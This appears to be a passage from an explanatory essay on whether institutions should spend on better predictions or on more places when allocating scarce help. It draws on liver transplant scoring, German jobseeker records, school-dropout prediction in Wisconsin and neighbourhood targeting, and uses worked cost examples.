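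PSC Support's later statement, *NLOS*, describes the recommendations in the review's draft report. The new score would be based on need and would not use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients could appeal, and they and their doctors would have a tool to calculate the score. In the transplant service's December 2025 *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the committee had completed its review and that the work would move to implementation.

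The recommended change from benefit to need is a choice between goals, not a correction like the cancer update, because nobody discovered that benefit was the wrong goal. The review gave patients and doctors a chance to argue about the goal, and they could do so usefully because they now knew what raised a patient's score. The British Liver Trust had told patients about the disadvantages of prioritising need. The sickest people may not live as long after a transplant, so the same number of livers may give fewer years of life.

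People can argue about who should get a scarce resource without a predictive model. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult donor hearts, as The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports. Under the old rule, children came after adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. Doctors and families objected that children were waiting five times as long as adults. They needed only the order of the queue and the waiting times to make their case.

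### Should a prediction decide at all?

Arvind Narayanan, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and Solon Barocas, who wrote the liver essay, object more broadly to *predictive optimization*, their term for making decisions about people by predicting their future. Their earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, argues that the practice has recurring flaws and that institutions should reject it in many cases. One flaw is a mismatch between what a model predicts and what the institution cares about. The five-year cap is an example, and so is using Ana's risk of unemployment to decide whether coaching would help her.

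*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) summarises the debate over using predictions to allocate resources. Critics argue that predictive systems often fail by their own standards, and a growing body of research suggests that many life events may be hard to predict by any method. Supporters emphasise that models can make better use of limited resources by directing them to the right people.

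The best-known defence comes from Kleinberg and colleagues, who introduced the term *prediction policy problems* in 2015. Perdomo explains that these are policy questions that a good prediction can answer without directly requiring an estimate of cause and effect. For example, a road crew deciding whether to salt a road already knows that salt prevents ice, so it mainly needs to find out whether the road will freeze.

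Both sides can be right, because some decisions meet this condition and others don't. If coaching cut everyone's risk by a third, it would reduce Ana's by 0.15 and Carla's by 0.10, and the office could maximise the benefit by choosing the people with the highest risk. With the effects assumed earlier, 0.05 for Ana and 0.15 for Carla, the same rule would pick Ana even though coaching would help Carla more. An office relying on the defence therefore needs evidence that benefit rises with risk, which more accurate risk scores cannot provide.

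Scarcity also weakens the critics' case. A court can release a defendant without taking that freedom from someone else, so it needs a good reason to detain a person for something they might do. A transplant service has to choose, because a liver given to one patient is unavailable to another. Narayanan and colleagues accept that it needs some principled way to do this and that human judgement alone could not handle thousands of possible recipients quickly enough. They do not think using an algorithm here is automatically wrong. The commenter on their essay adds that the UK's previous system also used a statistical formula. Rejecting the new score would have meant ranking patients by some other rule.

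Their moral objection is that prediction "bakes in a utilitarian worldview", in which the aim is to do the most good overall. This overstates how much prediction restricts the choice of aim. A transplant service can use predicted survival to put the sickest patients first, and proportional fairness uses predictions without always maximising the total. The objection is more convincing as a description of how institutions behave. Years of life are easy to add up, whereas no committee would want to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking, so the goal that is easiest to calculate can become the official one without much debate.

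Narayanan and colleagues think a society can adopt utilitarian rules, but should do so through a democratic process and not because the rules are convenient. The office would need to decide whether to give the last coaching place based on need or benefit, and let jobseekers take part in that decision, before anyone opens Ana's or Carla's file.

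## When do more places do more good than a better prediction?

Ana and Carla are competing for the last coaching place only because the office bought 100 places. With its current model, the office uses those places to reach 50 of the 200 jobseekers who would otherwise stay unemployed for a year. Suppose a better model would let it reach 60 with the same 100 places. The office could instead keep its current model, buy 50 more places at €1,000 each, and reach 68.

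| Purchase | Cost | Extra people found | Cost per extra person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better model | €40,000 | 10 | €4,000 |
| 50 more places | €50,000 | 18 | €2,778 |
| Better model at half the price | €20,000 | 10 | €2,000 |

The new places go to people further down the ranking, so they find 18 people in 50, compared with 25 in 50 for the original places. They are still better value unless the model costs less than about €27,800. The comparison also depends on how long the model can be used, because the office has to pay for places every year. A €40,000 model that stayed accurate for three years would find 30 extra people at €1,333 each.

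Coaching may not help everyone it reaches. If it works for one in three people, every figure in the last column triples and the order stays the same. If it works less often for the people only the better model finds, the case for buying that model is weaker.

### The prediction-access ratio

Perdomo turns this comparison into a general rule. His *prediction-access ratio* is

ratio = gain from a little more access / gain from a little better prediction

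A planner should add places if this ratio is larger than the cost of the extra places divided by the cost of the better prediction. For the office, the ratio is 18 / 10 = 1.8 and the cost ratio is €50,000 / €40,000 = 1.25, so it should add places. If the better prediction cost €20,000, the cost ratio would rise to 2.5 and the office should improve the prediction instead.

Perdomo then calculates the ratio for a simple case in which the benefit of an intervention varies between people along a bell curve. If there are places for a share α of the population, and the model explains a share γ² of the variation in benefit, the ratio is

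γ / α

A model that explains 4% of the variation has γ = 0.2. If there are places for 1% of people (α = 0.01), the ratio is 0.2 / 0.01 = 20, so adding places does more good for the money unless a small increase in α costs more than 20 times as much as an equal increase in γ. If there are places for 20% of people, the ratio falls to 1.

When places are scarce, adding more tends to do more good than improving the model, because a better model can only improve how existing places are used. If a programme serves one person in a hundred, switching to a perfect model would change nothing for at least 98 in every hundred. Better prediction does more good when places are already plentiful or very expensive, or when the current model explains almost none of the variation in outcomes. For yes-or-no benefits, such as whether someone finds a job, Perdomo's ratio is almost always higher, which strengthens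 the case for adding places.

The result applies to things that help most of the people who get them, such as vaccines or tutoring. Perdomo excludes cases like invasive medical tests, which can injure healthy patients. Predictions are also useful in those cases for deciding whom not to test. He also assumes that the planner knows the costs and can predict benefit, but an office with only a risk score cannot predict benefit.

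### German jobseekers

Employment services often want to find the people at greatest risk. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) adapts the ratio to that aim by measuring the share of the worst-off people whom a programme finds. It calls prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because a small improvement helps a lot when the model explains nothing, and also when the model is nearly perfect and the programme has exactly as many places as there are people in need.

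Most real programmes are somewhere in between. In the bell-curve model, if the predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation and there are no more places than people in need, a programme finds at least as many additional people in need by slightly increasing access as by improving prediction by the same amount. This holds when between 3% and 50% of the population is in need.

They tested the idea on German administrative records covering 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 periods of unemployment. They trained the model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, and tested it on people who did so in 2015. It explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions of this kind. About 15% of the periods lasted more than a year.

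With places for 10% of jobseekers, the model identified 28% of the long-term unemployed, compared with 10% for a lottery. With places for 25%, it identified 56%, compared with 25% for a lottery. In an office with 1,000 jobseekers, 150 of them heading for long-term unemployment, the model would therefore identify 42 of the 150 if there were 100 places, and 84 if there were 250. To reach three-quarters of the 150, the office would need places for about 40% of all its jobseekers.

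Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo then compared raising capacity by 10 percentage points with raising the share of variation the model explains by 10 points. Starting from the real model, they found more people by adding capacity, and the advantage was largest in small programmes. They simulated the better model by shrinking all of the real model's errors in the same proportion, but a real improvement might help mainly with one group, such as people who have just left school.

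Equal steps in capacity and prediction may also differ in cost. In an office with 1,000 jobseekers, ten points of capacity means 100 more places, or €100,000 a year at the invented price. Raising the variation explained from 15% to 25% might require only a cheap link to another database, or it might be impossible with the available data. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't by itself justify buying places. If the ratio were 2, the office should buy them only if the better model cost more than €50,000 a year.

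### When the goal changes the answer

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) calculates the trade-off directly from data, without assuming bell curves. One of its examples is a hypothetical cash programme in Ethiopia, based on a survey of 4,694 households. The programme can spend about $13 on a short questionnaire that lets a model estimate how poor a household is, or $100 on a payment to a household, both adjusted for local prices. It starts with questionnaires for 20% of households and payments for 5%.

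If the goal is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, that programme already has about the right balance between paying households and surveying them. Increasing the share of households it pays does far more good than increasing the share it surveys by the same amount, but costs about eight times as much.

They then tried a standard formula from development economics that gives more weight to poorer households. It counts $100 about seven times as much for a household living on $500 a year as for one living on $1,000, although both are below the line of $3 a day. The programme should now spend less on payments and more on questionnaires, because finding the poorest households matters much more. The data and prices are the same in both cases, so a planner who hasn't settled the goal can't tell whether a better prediction is worth buying.

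In the same paper's analysis of German jobseekers, most of the gain from prediction came from records of their past dealings with the employment agency. Four further groups of facts added comparatively little, so an office that holds the agency records may already have most of the useful information.

### Choosing neighbourhoods instead of people

An office may not need individual predictions. Suppose it has €100,000 for coaching and a prediction model. The model costs €20,000, which leaves enough for 80 coaching places, and 42 of these go to people who would otherwise stay unemployed. The office could instead spend the whole budget on coaching all 100 jobseekers in the neighbourhood with the highest unemployment. If 45 of them would otherwise stay unemployed, it reaches more such people without the model. If all neighbourhoods are alike, it reaches only 20.

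The model is more worthwhile with a bigger budget. If the office spends €200,000 on places alone, it has to move on to the second-worst neighbourhood, where perhaps 30 people would stay unemployed, so it finds 75 such people in total. If it also buys the model, which still costs €20,000, it can fund 180 places and might find 77.

In *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) compare treating the individuals predicted to have the lowest welfare with treating the worst-off units, such as schools, hospitals or neighbourhoods. They prove that targeting individuals works better only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high.

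In their simplest case, treatment helps everyone by the same amount, except people who are already too well off to gain that much. The units are evenly spread from worst to best, and everyone in a chosen unit gets treatment. Unit targeting is then sure to do at least as well if

p / B ≥ ρ × (1 − g × (1 − B / C))

where p is the price of the predictions, B is the budget, C is the cost of treating everyone, ρ is the average share of people too well off to benefit fully, and g runs from 0 for identical units to 1 for very unequal ones. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the budget would cover a fifth of the population. If g is 1, unit targeting is sure to match individual targeting once predictions cost 10% of the budget. If g is 0.25, predictions would have to cost 40%.

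Shirali and colleagues illustrate the result with US school districts, using household income as a stand-in for pupils' welfare. Unit targeting did better in eight districts around Los Angeles and in eight in New York State, while individual targeting did better in Utah. Inequality between the New York districts was almost twice that in Los Angeles and four times that in Utah. These comparisons assume that predictions cost 20% of the budget and that local administrators can exclude the best-off 30% of pupils almost without error and at no cost.

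Jacobsen and Kohli object to that last assumption because it gives unit targeting free information about individuals, while individual targeting must pay for it. In their version, everyone in a chosen unit gets aid. They also add a privacy requirement, since receiving an anti-poverty payment can reveal to neighbours that someone is poor. The requirement is a form of *differential privacy*, which means that changing one person's data must hardly affect what the system reveals to anyone else. In large populations, both kinds of targeting can meet this requirement with negligible loss, so privacy has little effect on which one to choose.

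The price of data matters much more. An office can rank neighbourhoods by assessing a sample of people in each, but to rank individuals it has to assess everyone it might select. Suppose there are places for 10% of people, 80% are too well off to benefit fully, and inequality between neighbourhoods is moderate (a Gini index of 0.1, where 0 means identical neighbourhoods). Ranking neighbourhoods is then the better choice under Jacobsen and Kohli's formula if assessing one person costs more than about 26% of the cost of a place, or €260 for a €1,000 place.

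A model can reduce the number of assessments, but some outcomes remain hard to predict. Whether one jobseeker gets on with an interviewer is largely chance, but such effects tend to average out across a neighbourhood, so unpredictability affects unit targeting less than individual targeting. However, these results compare worst-case guarantees, so individual targeting may do better in practice than they suggest. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mashiat and colleagues in which individually targeted outreach to prevent evictions did substantially better than outreach by neighbourhood.

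### What happened in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout, which ran from 2012 to 2023, provides a real test of both questions. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) analysed nearly a decade of its data. Each year, the system used more than 40 facts about each public-school pupil in grades 5 to 8 to estimate the pupil's probability of finishing high school on time, and it labelled about 11% of pupils high-risk.

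The system ranked pupils well. About 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. But it underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for White pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance was 80%, it predicted about 35% for White pupils and about 60% for others. A school that helped pupils with the lowest predictions first would therefore have put White pupils ahead of others who were equally at risk.

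About two-thirds of districts looked at the scores at least once a year, and counsellors mainly used them to decide which new high-school pupils to look at first. The state recommended starting with the high-risk group but did not require it. Liu and colleagues add that schools got no set instructions for acting on a score and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the high-risk label changed graduation rates by comparing pupils just on either side of its cut-off. These pupils had almost the same scores, so a jump in graduation at the cut-off would probably come from the label. Pupils labelled high-risk were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than those labelled moderate-risk, but the 95% interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6. The label may have had no effect or helped a lot. The comparison covers only pupils near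 the cut-off, so we can't tell from it whether the system helped those at much greater risk.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils and looked at the 11% each model rated most at risk. Of these pupils, 61% of those picked by the full model graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the school-level model. The table shows what this means for 1,000 pupils chosen by each model, under two assumptions about the help they get.

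| | Full model | School-level model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not graduate on time | 390 | 320 |
| Extra graduates if help adds 5 points to everyone's chances | 50 | 50 |
| Extra graduates if help works for one in five of those who would not graduate | 78 | 64 |

Perdomo and colleagues make the first assumption and conclude that the two methods would do equally well. The full model does better under the second assumption, which seems just as natural. We cannot tell from their data which assumption is right. The pupils chosen by the school-level model had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help, which would favour targeting schools.

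School-level targeting also allows different kinds of help. A state can give a struggling school smaller classes, which it can't do for one pupil. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. Juan Perdomo, the lead author, told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools or districts offered a "much more actionable way" to improve graduation. But this approach can miss struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10% of the pupils in the test were outside the school-level model's high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

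### What to spend on explanation

The comparisons between places and predictions omit several things an office has to plan for. If it hires coaches quickly, the new ones may be worse than the old. Improving the coaching might do more good than either adding places or improving the model. Waiting for more data can also do harm. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) shows that helping people now can be better than waiting when inequality or the budget is high.

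None of these models includes explanation tools either, but the office can judge their price in the same way. A tool that explains the existing scores adds no places and does not make the scores more accurate, so it can help the office find more people only if it improves how caseworkers use them. Haag's average gain from explanations would be about 0.9 percentage points in the invented office, or about 9 more correct decisions among 1,000 jobseekers.

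With the number of places fixed, finding one more person means taking a place from someone who would have got a job anyway. Each swap corrects two decisions, so 9 more correct decisions means 4 or 5 more people found. Finding people by adding places costs €2,778 each, so the tool is worth at most about €12,500 a year. With the gain of 0.5 points from the most reliable studies, it would be worth about €7,000, and that gain could easily be zero. These figures are rough because people in those experiments sorted cases without having to fill a fixed number of places.

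A simpler model might make the tool unnecessary. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo also tried a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper and that caseworkers could easily follow. It found 1% to 8% fewer long-term unemployed people than the complex model, depending on the number of places. If the invented office switched to such a tree and found 46 people instead of 50, about 11 more places would make up the difference. The tree would be the better choice if the complex model and its explanation software together cost over €11,000 a year more than the tree.

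This calculation covers only explanations meant to improve the office's choices, not the letter that helps Ana challenge her decision. The office owes her that letter even if it never leads to more people getting coaching, so the office should not weigh the letter's cost against the cost of places.
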